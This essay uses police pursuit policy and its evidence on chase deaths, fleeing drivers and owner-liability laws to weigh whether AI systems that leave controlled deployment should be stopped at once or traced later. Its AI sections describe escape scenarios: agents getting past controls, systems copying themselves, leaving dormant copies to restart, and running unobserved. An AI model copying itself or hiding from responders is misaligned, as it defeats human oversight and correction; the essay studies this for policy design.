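# Trace Later or Stop Now: What Police Pursuit Policy Suggests for Locating AI Systems That Leave Controlled Deployment

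## The comparison and what it assumes

Police pursuit policy is the set of rules for when officers may chase a vehicle. In an ordinary case, an officer signals a driver to pull over, perhaps for speeding, and the driver keeps going. The officer can chase the car until it stops, crashes or gets away. The officer can also fire a small GPS tracker onto the car, drop back and follow it on a map, or note the number plate, let the car go and visit the registered owner the next day.

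Chasing is a form of interdiction, which means stopping a person, vehicle or AI system while it is still fleeing. Using a tracker or knocking on the driver's door later is a form of later apprehension, in which the flight continues and the police find the driver or the car afterwards. Many forces now restrict chases and rely on later apprehension instead. In the opening letter of *Vehicular Pursuits* (2023), the Police Executive Research Forum's guide for American police chiefs, the Forum's director, Chuck Wexler, reasons that police "can get a suspect another day" but cannot get back a life. If a driver ignores the signal to stop but otherwise obeys the traffic laws, the guide advises officers to follow only long enough to record the car's plate, make, model and colour, and then break off.

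A similar choice can arise with AI. People can steal the files that make up an AI system, a system can copy itself to machines its operator does not run, or AI agents can get past the controls around them, as in the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face. The operator or a government can then try to shut the system down at once, or let it go for the moment and rely on records to find it later. It is an open question whether records of chips, computing customers and model files could make it possible to find the system later. Police pursuits of cars are a useful test because police have tried both approaches.

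*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) already makes part of the comparison. It proposes tying the actions of AI agents to a person or company, and points out that license plates and registries do this for cars and drivers. The analogy does not extend to police chases, or to what the police should do once the car has gone.

### Who answers for it, and where it is

Number plates and tracking tags do different jobs but are easy to confuse. Registration is an official record that links an identifier, such as a number plate or a chip's serial number, to the party responsible for the thing. A tag is a device or signal that reports where the thing is, whoever holds it. Police can use a plate to look up a name and address, but not the car's current location. A tag gives them that location without identifying the driver.

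When a car is stolen, its plate leads police to the victim, who knows no better than they do where the car went, while a tracker leads them to the car. The difference hardly matters when owners drive their own correctly registered cars, because those cars are parked at their registered addresses most nights. Software has no obvious equivalent to this match between registered address and location.

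Cameras that read number plates fall between identifying a car and tracking it. CJTEC's *Vehicle Stoppage and Pursuit Management for Law Enforcement Agencies*, a brief from an American consortium that evaluates police technology, explains that these cameras record the plate, the date and the place, but give only a "snapshot" and cannot follow a car in real time. With enough cameras, a plate number begins to work like a tracking tag. The Police Executive Research Forum has separate rules for identification and tracking. Under one, officers should break off a pursuit when they know who the suspect is and can safely make the arrest later. Under another, they should break off once a helicopter, drone or GPS device is tracking the car.

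AI also raises the problem of attribution, which means establishing which system carried out an observed action and whose system it is. This rarely comes up with cars, because an officer can see which car ran the light, but it may take real work when the action is a string of commands arriving over the internet. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, split the problem in two. What they call thin identity connects an AI's action to the human who should answer for it. Thick identity distinguishes the AI itself, as a lasting unit with its own goals, from all the others. Knowing either kind of identity is different from knowing the AI's location. A court could know which company must answer for an agent without knowing which machines are running it, and an inspector could find a rack of chips working at full load without knowing whose model is on them.

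### What there is to find

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. Most of today's models are neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers to one another through vast numbers of connections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of one such connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. The main stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

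This process produces a file of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Anyone with access to the file can also copy it, and the owner may not notice because the original stays in place. Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during the process, so they may have to keep track of many slightly different versions of one model, including some they never released.

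Compute means the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. Bengio and colleagues stress that AI needs it at both stages. A weights file does nothing by itself. To produce even one word of output, a computer has to put the input through a long calculation that uses the stored numbers. This process is called inference, and large models generally need specialised chips for it. As Arbel and colleagues put it, "An AI with no compute cannot even run". This is probably the best reason to take the comparison with cars seriously, because a running model has to be on a chip just as a moving car has to be on a road, and a chip is a physical object that somebody made, sold and plugged in.

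An AI agent is a model with added software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and keeping notes. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, describes an agent as a stack with four layers, from the bottom up: hardware, the model and the software that directs it, memory, and the connections through which it acts. These layers can be in different places. An operator who runs the model on site needs powerful hardware there, but an ordinary laptop is enough if the agent sends its requests to a commercial provider's model, because the provider's data centre does the heavy calculation.

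An agent can therefore be in two places at once: the laptop that holds its instructions and memory, and the data centre that runs its model. Even looking for one data centre may be a mistake, since a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. Where the model runs also affects who can observe the agent. A provider that runs the model has a log of the requests and can close the account. Bollinger and colleagues judge that an agent running entirely on its operator's own machines leaves "close to zero" traces for an outsider to see.

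### Six assumptions

The Police Executive Research Forum packs much of the case for waiting into one rule. Officers should not chase if they know the suspect's identity, if they can arrest the suspect later, and if the delay does not significantly raise the risk to the community. Police can leave a good deal unsaid here, because cars have plates and do not multiply. With the unsaid parts put back, the argument rests on six assumptions. ("Fleeing" implies no motive in any of them. Stolen weights travel because a thief moves them.)

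1. *Stopping at once causes harm that waiting avoids.* If chases hurt nobody, police would have little reason to give them up. The AI counterpart is the damage that an emergency shutdown does, and this varies enormously. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a news article of September 2026, describes a commercial product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It also describes a procedure at the AI developer OpenAI under which staff must pause an agent's activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Interdiction on that scale costs some lost work, and waiting saves almost nothing.

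At the other extreme, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers systems so widely spread that responders would have to shut down networks or even power supplies, breaking supply chains and causing life-support equipment to fail. Waiting would avoid a great deal of harm, but these are also the cases in which the uncontrolled system is most dangerous. By contrast, a car chase over a broken tail light can be as deadly as a chase after a murderer, which is why it is often easy to decide that the chase is not worth it.

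2. *The fleeing thing carries an identifier that others can read.* The law puts a plate on every car, and an officer needs only a few seconds behind it. For AI the candidates include a chip's serial number, a customer account, a credential attached to an agent's messages, and a model fingerprint, meaning a feature of a model's weights or answers that allows someone to recognise a copy. Most of these are visible only to particular companies. An outsider could in principle see an agent's traffic going to a known model provider, but Bollinger and colleagues found that legitimate developers now produce so much of the same traffic that volume alone is no guide. Identifiers also come off. Chan and colleagues note that people can strip identifying data from content and may be able to remove watermarks, the hidden patterns that mark where it came from. Drivers can unscrew their plates too, of course.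 But a car without plates stands out, and internet traffic with no name attached to it is perfectly normal.

3. *The identifier leads to someone the authorities can hold to account.* A plate is worth little if the owner can say "I wasn't driving" and close the door. Some places therefore have an owner-onus rule, which makes the registered owner name the driver or risk prosecution as the driver. The AI counterparts are a developer that must answer for its model and a know-your-customer check, a provider's duty to establish who is renting its compute. As Chan and colleagues describe the general mechanism, someone verifies a legal identity and then links it to the agent or its actions. The name need not be public, just as a plate does not display the owner's. At present, though, customers can buy access to commercial models under pseudonyms, according to Bollinger and colleagues.

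Arbel and colleagues would go further and have agents act through a new kind of company with identifiable human owners. The company's digital certificate would accompany every legally valid action. That could work for an agent signing a contract, but an agent breaking into a computer doesn't need a certificate. Also, a car's owner can usually hand over the car, but a developer whose model has copied itself elsewhere may be unable to hand it over, even if fully responsible for it.

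4. *The thing remains one thing and can still be found.* Tomorrow morning there will still be one car, weighing a tonne or more, in one place. Thieves can respray it or break it up for parts, but they cannot turn it into fifty cars. An AI system can become many, and it can also become none. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant in 2030 that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and calls in agents built on other companies' models. When federal agents turn up three months later about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, some of the software involved no longer exists.

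Model weights are the clearest case of the problem of numbers, because there may be many copies to find. *The Closing Window (2026)*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a dangerous model whose weights have reached only a limited group. Authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but verifying that nobody had already made another copy would be "extremely difficult", and the model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster of chips. Police can find a car with a working tracker even if they don't know who owns it, but a tag on one copy of the weights would not help authorities find the others.

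5. *The harm done meanwhile is tolerable.* A speeding driver who gets home unpunished will probably do little damage overnight. An armed kidnapper might, and most of the argument over pursuit policy is about where to draw that line. In the CJTEC brief Michael McCarthy, a lieutenant in the Michigan State Police, puts it as a question for each force: is tracking the vehicle enough, "or do you need to apprehend the vehicle now?" For AI the answer depends on what the system can do and how fast. Human hacking campaigns unfold over weeks or months, by the account of Bollinger and colleagues, while an AI agent could gather the resources it needs in hours. It would not need much money either. They put the cost of a highly active agent's output at around $75 a day. A delay that is trivial for a car, one night, may be long enough for an agent to move, earn, copy and hide. And some harm leaves nothing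 to come back to: Gruetzemacher sets apart a class of scenarios in which regaining control is impossible, and in those an arrest the next day is no remedy.

6. *Later capture ends the matter, and the prospect of it deters flight.* When the police have the driver and the car, the episode is over. If drivers came to believe that nobody would chase them and nobody would call the next day, more of them might run, and the CJTEC brief does list deterring future flight among the possible benefits of a pursuit. Later apprehension has to supply that deterrence some other way, by making the knock on the door likely.

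Both halves are doubtful for AI. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart once responders relax their measures, so containing it and eliminating it are separate tasks. Arbel and colleagues argue that penalties could deter an AI agent that pursues goals, since a competent agent would avoid acts whose penalties outweigh their gains. However, the law would have to penalize the right agent, because penalizing a different AI would have no deterrent effect. Gruetzemacher expects strong defences to discourage a system that is considering an attempt to take control. These are arguments about how a goal-directed system ought to behave, and nobody has yet shown that one holds back because it might be caught. Deterrence is more familiar when applied to people, such as a thief thinking of copying the weights or a developer deciding how much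 to spend on guarding them.

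## What happened when police restricted chases

Several of the police forces that restricted chases have since loosened their rules again, which allows a before-and-after comparison. This helps test two of the assumptions above, that chases cause harm which waiting avoids and that drivers still have a reason to pull over once they know nobody will chase them. The evidence about harm is much better, because American authorities keep at least a rough count of the people who die in chases, while nobody has a national count of the drivers who ran.

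### Deaths and injuries in the United States

Hendrix, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Police Pursuit Fatalities in the US, 2009 to 2023*, counted 5,425 fatal crashes involving police pursuits over 15 years. Deaths rose by 2% a year even after adjustment for population and the number of crashes. Sherman (2026), in *High Speed Pursuits Are Dangerous For All*, reports more than 6,300 deaths over a 15-year period, or about 420 a year, and 30% of those killed were bystanders. National surveys cited by Hendrix and colleagues put the number of pursuits at about 68,000 a year, which implies very roughly one death for every 160 pursuits.

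The federal data behind such counts are incomplete. Reporters at the San Francisco Chronicle found 662 people who died in chases from 2017 through 2021 but did not appear in the federal figures. Some omissions were deliberate, such as cases in which an officer rammed the car on purpose, but hundreds had no such explanation. The Policing Project's *An Act Restricting Vehicle Pursuits*, a model law from New York University's law school, cites the newspaper's own count of more than 3,000 dead from 2017 to 2022, including over 500 bystanders. Bystanders were about one in six of the dead in that count, roughly half of Sherman's share. The two counts probably define bystanders differently, since a passenger in the fleeing car, for example, could be counted either way.

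More than 90% of chases start with a traffic violation, according to the Police Executive Research Forum, and by the Chronicle's count only one in fifteen of the people killed died in a chase over a violent crime. Drivers who run from a ticket are often hiding something worse, but rarely something much worse. When the California Highway Patrol caught fleeing drivers in 2020, the most common charges were for stolen cars, drunk driving, resisting arrest and driving without a valid licence. Fewer than 1% of arrests included attempted murder, the most serious charge.

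The Forum concludes from figures like these that officers should chase only if the suspect has committed a violent crime and poses an imminent threat of committing another. The danger the suspect creates by driving away at speed does not count towards that threat. If it did, the rule would allow almost any chase, because being chased is often what makes the driver dangerous.

The Forum also answers two worries that police chiefs tend to raise. The first is that drivers will keep speeding after the police drop back. In interviews with jail inmates who had recently fled, about 75% said they would slow down once they felt safe, which in a town meant about two blocks without lights or a siren behind them. These are recollections from people who were caught, so the figure deserves some caution. The second worry is that everyone will flee if the police don't chase. The Forum's evidence against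 this includes Orlando, Florida, where felonies fell by 1.1% in 2004, the year the police adopted a stricter policy. But that is one city in one year, and a count of felonies doesn't measure how many drivers fled. The Forum concedes that none of the agencies that limited pursuits had measured which policies work best.

The paper's example of Milwaukee, Wisconsin, is more informative because police there both tightened and loosened their rules. In 2009 three chases killed four bystanders. The following March the department limited chases to violent felonies, and the number of chases fell from 167 in 2009 to 68 in 2010. In June 2015 it allowed chases of carjacked vehicles, and the annual total rose from 99 to 263. In September 2017 it added reckless driving and drug dealing from cars, and the total rose from 369 to 940 the next year. Injuries and deaths fell and rose with the number of chases.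 The dead included the first Milwaukee officer to die in the line of duty since 1996, who crashed while chasing a reckless driver.

### New Zealand restricts chases and partly reverses

New Zealand also restricted chases, but nationally, with a single police force and better records of the drivers who got away. The change began with a joint review by the police and the Independent Police Conduct Authority, which oversees them. *Fleeing Drivers in New Zealand* (2019) endorsed the existing policy and made eight recommendations, including changes to training and to how police recorded and investigated these events. It also called for research into why some drivers flee.

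By late 2020 police managers wanted to go further. In an internal police paper, *Fleeing driver events*, Larsen (2020) proposed that officers ask whether their original reason for stopping a car outweighed the risk of death or serious injury. Larsen expected that in most circumstances it would not, in which case investigators would find the driver later. At the time police caught 40% of fleeing drivers at the pursuit stage and 30% through later investigation. Larsen acknowledged that fewer chases might mean fewer arrests overall but judged the gain in safety worth it.

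The paper reported encouraging results from a trial in the Canterbury district, where officers were already working this way. The number of drivers who fled, including those police chose not to chase, had fallen by 35% since January 2020. A loss of deterrence would have raised that number, but some of the fall may reflect officers signalling fewer drivers to stop. The Canterbury officers were also learning to decide whether they would chase before they signalled a driver, and a driver who isn't signalled cannot flee.

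The national policy of December 2020 put safety ahead of immediate arrest. Newshub, a New Zealand news outlet, later published crash and death figures for the years on either side of it:

| Year | Policy | Crashes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Earlier policy | 617 | 12 |
| 2019 | Earlier policy | 656 | 8 |
| 2020–2022 | Restricted from December 2020 | 400 to 600 a year | 2 or 3 a year |
| 2023 | Loosened from May | 676 | 9 |

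The restriction can explain only part of the fall in deaths shown in the third row, because deaths had already dropped in 2020, when the new policy was in force for only the last weeks of the year. Covid lockdowns had emptied the roads, as Jacinta Cording, a University of Canterbury psychologist who has interviewed fleeing drivers, pointed out to Newshub. Officers in some districts had also changed their habits before the policy took effect. The policy probably did help to keep deaths low in 2021 and 2022, when it was formally in force.

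The New Zealand Ministry of Transport's *Improving Police Enforcement Powers to Deter Fleeing Drivers* (2022), a briefing to the transport minister, confirms that injuries fell, but adds that the proportion of offenders whom police failed to identify rose by 64%. This is a relative rise, so a share of 30%, for example, would have become about 49%. Investigators often could not get further when the vehicle register was wrong or the registered owner would not cooperate. The briefing also mentions that some offenders thought there was little consequence for fleeing, as the policy's critics had feared.

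Recorded incidents of drivers fleeing police also rose, more than doubling after 2020 according to Newshub. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from more drivers fleeing. In *IPCA comment on Police media release* (2022), Judge Doherty, chair of the Independent Police Conduct Authority, attributes part of it to police now recording every driver who failed to stop and fled, whether or not anyone gave chase. This change would also lower the proportion of drivers identified, because the newly counted drivers include many whom nobody followed. Recorded incidents had been rising every year for a decade, so the restriction cannot have started the trend.

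The police commissioner, Andrew Coster, nevertheless found the pattern bad enough to change the policy. Announcing the change in New Zealand Police's *Fleeing driver framework in place* (2023), he cited the increase in flight, the drop in identification and drivers who had become "more brazen". The new policy took effect on 29 May 2023 and allows officers to weigh the threat a driver poses, the seriousness of the suspected offence and the risk of further offending. The reversal was partial, as the force's public statement of its policy, *Fleeing driver*, still puts safety before immediate arrest.

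Deaths went back up to nine in 2023, but police told Newshub that only one of them happened while officers were actively pursuing the car. In another case, officers had chased the car and then given up. In a third, they had signalled the driver, realised that the car would not stop and let it go. In the remaining six, they never pursued. A ban on chases could therefore have directly prevented at most two of the nine deaths. Drivers who expected a chase may have driven more dangerously from the start, which is roughly what Cording had warned of when the policy changed, but nine deaths are too few to test the idea.

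The police also reported that fewer drivers fled after May 2023 and that officers caught more of those who did. This is the best evidence from New Zealand that chasing deters drivers from fleeing, though it covers only the first year and comes from the force defending the change. In Cording's interviews, some young drivers said that under the restrictive policy they believed certain manoeuvres, such as driving on the wrong side of the road, would make the police call off a chase, and they did these things deliberately. Some also said they wouldn't run if they knew the police helicopter was overhead. Those drivers were apparently deterred by the near certainty of being found, which a helicopter can provide without a patrol car chasing them.

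### Washington State and the argument over stolen cars

New Zealand's figures give little information about other crime. In Washington State, other crime, particularly car theft, became the main subject of debate. A new law, House Bill 1054, took effect in July 2021 and bound every police force in the state. According to Axios' *Loosening limits on police pursuits divides lawmakers*, officers could no longer start a chase over theft or other low-level crimes. They could still chase people suspected of murder, rape or kidnapping, but only with probable cause, a higher standard of evidence than before. For drunk driving, reasonable suspicion remained enough.

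Chases became much rarer. The Herald's *Law enforcement in Snohomish County continues to seek balance for pursuits* (2025) cites a University of Washington study in which the State Patrol had 1,272 pursuits in 2020 and 70% fewer in 2022. Dom Campese of the Washington Coalition for Police Accountability, which supported the law, told the newspaper that officers had claimed to be unsure of the law's limits and had more or less stopped chasing anyone. Drivers seem to have noticed, as police representatives quoted in Northwest News Network's *Washington police say drivers aren't stopping for them* (2022) described refusals to stop as once unusual and now "incredibly common".

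The legislature loosened the law in 2023. Reasonable suspicion was again enough to justify a chase for the listed crimes, which now included domestic violence and vehicular assault. Officers had to notify a supervisor instead of asking permission. In 2024 Initiative 2113 loosened the law further, allowing a chase whenever an officer reasonably believes that someone has broken a traffic or criminal law.

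Car thefts rose and then fell, as the law's opponents would expect. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, they rose by 75.3% between 2021 and 2023 and fell by 31.7% from 2023 to 2024, according to the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs. Police leaders believe thefts rose because thieves learned that they could drive away, and fell once thieves learned that this no longer worked.

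State senator Manka Dhingra, who chaired the committee responsible for the law, disagreed. Dhingra told Axios that car thefts had also risen in states that had not changed their pursuit rules, including neighbouring Oregon. A national wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts contributed to the rise. The later drop is also weaker evidence than it looks, because part of it may have come before the change that supposedly caused it. The 2023 amendment did not add car theft to the list, so officers could not chase someone merely for stealing a car until the 2024 initiative took effect.

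*The economics of crime deterrence*, a University of Missouri doctoral dissertation, helps address this dispute with the synthetic control method. It combines data from other states into an artificial "Washington" that resembles the real one before the law, then compares the two afterwards. Car thefts in the real Washington rose sharply and stayed high relative to the artificial one, even after allowing for Covid and the Kia and Hyundai thefts. Dhingra's point about other states is a good objection to the raw figures, but it is much weaker here because the comparison already includes the rise in other states.

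The evidence comes from only one state, and the method can't separate the effect of the chase law from the effects of the many other changes in Washington at the same time. House Bill 1054 also covered other police tactics, and Democrats passed it as part of a package of police reforms after the murder of George Floyd. If those reforms also made officers less active, some of the extra thefts are due to the reforms rather than the chase law.

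A rise in thefts doesn't necessarily mean that more people started stealing cars, either. The Snohomish County sheriff, Susanna Johnson, described one person who had stolen more than 100 cars in a year. If the police fail to catch someone like that, thefts go up even if nobody else changes their behaviour. Criminologists call the benefit of locking up such a person incapacitation, to distinguish it from deterrence, and theft totals don't separate the two. Police could restore incapacitation by reliably finding a small number of prolific thieves later, while deterrence depends on what every potential thief believes.

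The evidence on whether Washington's law saved lives is thin. Martina Morris, a retired University of Washington professor who campaigned to keep the law, searched public reports and found three deaths from police pursuits in the 18 months after it took effect, compared with nine in the 18 months before. Critics pointed to different numbers from the state's traffic safety commission, whose research director replied that its data were not designed to track pursuit deaths and would undercount them. The dissertation finds no change in total traffic deaths, but pursuits account for only about 1% of road deaths nationally, so a drop from nine to three would be too small to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. Morris's count covers pursuit deaths specifically, but it is small and comes from a campaigner.

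### Connecticut and Las Vegas

The latest American figures come from two places that have moved in opposite directions on pursuit policy. Connecticut has kept its 2019 policy, which generally restricts chases to violent crimes or other urgent circumstances, according to Police1's *Conn. police terminated 80% of pursuits early due to restrictions in 2025* (2026). University of Connecticut researchers reviewed 396 pursuits from 2025. Officers called off about 80% of them, according to 98Q's *Study Finds Most Connecticut Police Chases Called Off Early*, a local radio report on the study. Crashes occurred in 16% and injuries in 7%. Ken Barone, one of the researchers, sees the high cancellation rate as a sign that officers are weighing the risks.

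That seems fair, but the finding is about police officers. It doesn't show whether anyone caught the drivers later, or whether more drivers fled because they expected the police to give up. The records are also incomplete, with 68 departments reporting pursuits and 30 municipal departments sending nothing.

Las Vegas also had a strict policy, and its police carried out only 51 chases in 2024 and 60 in 2025. Sheriff Kevin McMahill loosened the rules early in 2026. The Las Vegas Police Protective Association's *Updated Pursuit Policy*, a union notice to its members, lists the new grounds for a chase as stolen vehicles, visibly impaired driving, and vehicles linked to major cases or a continuing series of crimes. In July, *Changes to Las Vegas Metro Police Policy Target DUI, Stolen Vehicle Suspects* (Puit, 2026) reported McMahill's explanation that criminals had learned they could usually escape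 by speeding away, and would go on committing crimes if the police "just let them go constantly". In KTNV's *‘You’re not imagining it’*, a local television report, he went further, saying that nobody in the middle of a crime would stop any more.

McMahill was well placed to know, but gave no count of drivers who refused to stop, before or after. In 2023 the Forum had recommended that police forces log every vehicle that flees without a chase. Such a log from Las Vegas would have been better evidence than interviews.

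The harms of the change are easier to see. By the time of its report, KTNV had tracked at least a dozen chases under the new policy. On April 4, a chase of a stolen car ended in a collision with an unrelated vehicle and sent four people to hospital. Chases in Las Vegas were dangerous even under the old rules, with a crash rate of 43% according to KTNV's *What LVMPD's use of force report shows* (2026). A strict policy evidently makes chases rarer without making the remaining ones safe, perhaps because the suspects police can still chase have the most to lose.

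Calling off a chase doesn't always end the danger. Earlier in 2026, Puit reports, police in the Las Vegas area stopped pursuing a man in a stolen bus, who kept driving recklessly and killed a motorcyclist. This case and the New Zealand deaths show that a ban would save fewer people than die in chases, because some of the drivers would have crashed anyway.

### Lives saved and deterrence lost

Even with that correction, the evidence strongly suggests that restricting chases saves lives. The dissertation on Washington also examined a group of American cities that limited chases to violent felonies. It found that fatal pursuit accidents fell when it compared the change in each city with the change over the same period in cities without that limit. In New York City, police chases rose from about 8 a month to more than 160 between 2022 and early 2025. jasher's *New Research Highlights the Cost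 of Police Pursuits* summarises a paper on the surge by John Hall and Justin Nix, which found that collisions rose in proportion to chases, then fell sharply after the department cut chases by about three-quarters. The cut followed a February 2025 rule that, according to Police Magazine's *NYPD Restricts Vehicle Pursuits to Suspects Wanted for Serious Crimes* (2025), ended chases over traffic infractions and non-violent misdemeanors.

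The same studies weaken the broad claim that crime rises wherever police stop chasing. Hall and Nix found no credible reduction in shootings or robberies when New York's chases multiplied, and no increase when chases became rarer. In the group of cities, car thefts did not change overall, although individual cities varied. The Policing Project's *Measuring the Costs and Benefits Associated With Vehicle Pursuit Policies* compares two neighbouring forces in Virginia that tightened their rules differently. Chases became shorter in Roanoke County and much less frequent in Roanoke City, and there was no evidence that either change increased crime. Data from two small forces could easily miss a modest increase, and New York's robbers may not be the offenders most responsive to chase policy. But if restricting chases had a large general effect on crime, at least one of these studies should have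 found it, and none did.

Washington is the exception and should not be dismissed. The dissertation suggests that the difference may come from the policy itself, since the state removed officers' discretion altogether while the cities did not. Publicity may matter too. A thief is more likely to have heard of a state law that politicians argued about for three years than of a paragraph in one city's police manual, though that is a guess.

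The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a sweeping and well-known chase ban probably reduces the deterrence of car theft or the incapacitation of car thieves. Police in New Zealand, Washington and Las Vegas all reported that more drivers were refusing to stop, but none of them separated the effect of the rules from other changes at the time. Flight was also increasing elsewhere. The Minnesota State Patrol told the Forum in 2022 that the number of drivers fleeing its traffic stops had risen by 150% in five years.

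It makes sense that restricting chases would work least well for car theft. Police in Washington in 2022 had little chance of tracing a thief who had outrun them, because they had only the victim's license plate to go on.

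## Tracing a driver from the registered owner, and why stolen cars defeat it

When the police let a fleeing car go, the number plate is often the only lead they have. In 2006 Queensland passed a law, the first of its kind in Australia, to help officers use the plate to identify the driver. *An alternative to pursuit* (2011), a report by the state's police watchdog, the Crime and Misconduct Commission, examined the results.

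The law depends on two of the six assumptions: that the fleeing car carries an identifier officers can read, and that the identifier leads to someone accountable for the car. Both usually hold when people flee in their own cars.

### How the Queensland law works

In one of the Commission's examples, officers see a car leaving the scene of a suspected arson. They look up the plate, confirm that the car isn't stolen and signal the driver to stop. The driver speeds off, which is itself an evasion offence, even if the officers don't know who was driving. The signal has to come from a police vehicle, but it can be a wave of the hand, a siren or flashing lights.

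Instead of chasing the car, officers go to the registered owner's address and serve a notice. Under the 2006 law, the owner had four business days to reply with a statutory declaration, a formal written statement that it is a crime to falsify. Owners could name the driver, or declare that they had sold the car before the offence or that someone had taken it illegally. Owners who didn't know who had been driving could say so and describe how they had tried to find out.

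If the owner doesn't reply, the law treats the owner as the driver. Under this owner-onus rule, the owner has to show that someone else was probably driving, whereas prosecutors would normally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt who the driver was. Queensland already had a similar rule for speeding and red-light cameras, where the penalties were much lighter. A driver convicted of evasion faced a fine of up to $20,000 or three years in prison. The court could also impound the car for up to three months, or confiscate it permanently if the driver had committed another evasion offence within the previous three years.

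Queensland has since made the law much stricter, largely along lines the Commission recommended. The *Police Powers and Responsibilities Act 2000*, in a 2026 text from the state's official law website, Queensland Legislation, gives owners 14 business days to reply but requires much more information. Owners who don't know who was driving must state where they were at the time, where the car is usually kept, who else can drive it, how those people get access to it and how often they use it. If the owner names someone, police can serve the same kind of notice on that person, and then on anyone that person names.

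Owners also risk more than before by staying silent. Failing to reply without a reasonable excuse is now a separate offence, and owners who leave out information they should have put in the declaration generally need the court's permission to use it in their defence later. A driver convicted of evasion loses their licence for two years and faces at least 50 days in prison or a fine of 50 penalty units, the units Queensland uses to set fines ($5,000 at their 2011 value). The maximum rises to five years in prison for evasion at night, in company or after certain earlier convictions.

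The law protects some owners. For example, a parent who lends a car to a child can ask the court not to impound it if the child fled without the parent's knowledge and consent.

### How often police found the driver

Queensland police later identified the driver in about 40% of the chases they abandoned in 2006 and 69% of those they abandoned in 2010. They also came to abandon a much larger share of chases, 73% in 2010 compared with 34% in 2000. Multiplying the 2010 figures gives a rough estimate for all chases that year. Police abandoned the chase and later identified the driver in about half of them, and abandoned it without ever identifying anyone in a little under a quarter, or about 70 chases.

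That is a good record, and not very different from New Zealand's, where investigators in 2020 later found half of the drivers who had at first got away.

The new law probably doesn't explain the whole rise, though. Some of it may have come from a change in which chases police abandoned. Officers who choose to drop back have often had a good look at the plate, while a driver who outruns them may be gone before anyone can read it. As police called off more chases early, the abandoned ones would have become easier to solve even under the old law.

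The Commission also reported that the share of all recorded evasion offences that police solved fell from 74% in 2006 to 63% in 2010. This is consistent with the rise to 69% because the two figures cover different cases. The figure for all recorded offences also includes drivers whom officers caught at the end of a chase and drivers they never chased. The Commission attributed much of the decline to officers losing faith in the law and doing less follow-up work.

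Even the 63% is probably too high. Officers told the Commission that they sometimes didn't record an evasion when they saw no realistic way to investigate it. The unrecorded cases are therefore likely to be the hardest ones, such as stolen cars and cars whose plates nobody could read.

Of the evasion charges against adults that reached court, 91% ended in a finding of guilt, but a case only gets to court once police have a suspect. Queensland police recorded 4,280 evasion offences in the law's first four years, and about 2,400 charges reached court. If the 91% rate applied to all of those charges, roughly half of the recorded offences led to a finding of guilt.

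Those convictions usually brought light penalties. When evasion was the only charge, the most common fine was $300, the same as for talking on a mobile phone while driving. Courts ordered the car impounded in only 6% of guilty cases. Some officers told the Commission that tracing a driver hardly seemed worth the work for such penalties, which may be one reason the later law sets a minimum penalty.

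### Police kept chasing

The law was meant to give officers a reason not to chase. The Commission checked whether it did in a random sample of 300 evasion offences from 2008 to 2010. The pursuit policy allowed a chase in 97 of them, and officers chased in 72 of those 97 (74%). One officer told the researchers that the law "wouldn't necessarily be at the forefront of making a decision on pursuing". None of the officers the Commission asked about a hypothetical case said they would rely on the law instead of chasing.

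Chases per head of population fell by 56% between 2000 and 2010, but the Commission's statistical analysis found that the law had only a very small immediate effect. Coroners' inquests into pursuit deaths, closer supervision and a police union that told its members not to chase at all probably contributed too.

Officers mostly used the law after a chase, or for traffic offences and other minor matters where the policy ruled a chase out. The policy at the time allowed them to chase a car they knew or reasonably suspected was stolen, but not a driver who had only run a red light. Police therefore used tracing in many of the cases where the driver was likely to be the owner or someone the owner knew. This makes tracing look more effective than it would if police relied on it for everything.

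It is unclear whether the stricter law has raised the identification rate since 2010. The Commission recommended that police report each year the proportion of pursuits they later solved. Queensland still publishes pursuit data, but the state's catalogue entry for the *Annual CCC Police Pursuits Report 2024* (2025) lists only pursuit numbers, definitions and percentages of the total. (The CCC is the Commission's successor.) The 69% from 2010 is therefore still the best official figure for Queensland, but it dates from when the law was easier for owners to evade.

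### Owners who won't say, and registers that don't know

The 2006 law required owners to make a declaration, but not one that helped police identify the driver. Officers interviewed by the Commission said that owners most often replied that they didn't know who had been driving. Some owners took the blame as the presumed driver rather than name a friend or relative. Police also pointed out that an owner who could prove they had been somewhere else could ignore the notice, produce the proof in court and go free without naming anyone.

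The same problem was clearer in New Zealand in 2022, because the law there didn't presume that the owner was driving. In its advice that year, the Ministry of Transport explained that an owner who refused to identify a fleeing driver, or lied about it, could be fined up to $20,000. Courts usually imposed about $1,500. A driver convicted of fleeing could lose their licence and their car, and a third offence could mean prison. An owner who had been driving, or who wanted to protect the driver, therefore usually did better by refusing to answer.

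New Zealand's police wanted to close this gap by making owners liable for the evasion itself, much as Queensland does. The ministry opposed the idea, arguing that making owners prove they weren't driving would probably conflict with the right to be presumed innocent under the country's Bill of Rights Act. An owner who didn't know who had taken the car, or knew but couldn't prove it, might lose their licence for someone else's offence. The ministry expected poorer owners to suffer most, since they would find it harder to understand the law and challenge decisions.

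These are serious objections, and Queensland's safeguards answer only some of them. An owner there can give a reasonable excuse, and can reply "I don't know" as long as they provide the details the law asks for. But the rule works by penalizing silence, which always carries some risk of punishing an owner who has done nothing wrong. That risk is small for a car with one regular driver and much greater for a car whose keys hang by the door of a shared house.

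The ministry preferred to let police impound the car for 28 days when they reasonably believed the owner had lied or refused to cooperate. It conceded that some owners would still refuse, because repeat offenders who admitted to driving would lose the car anyway.

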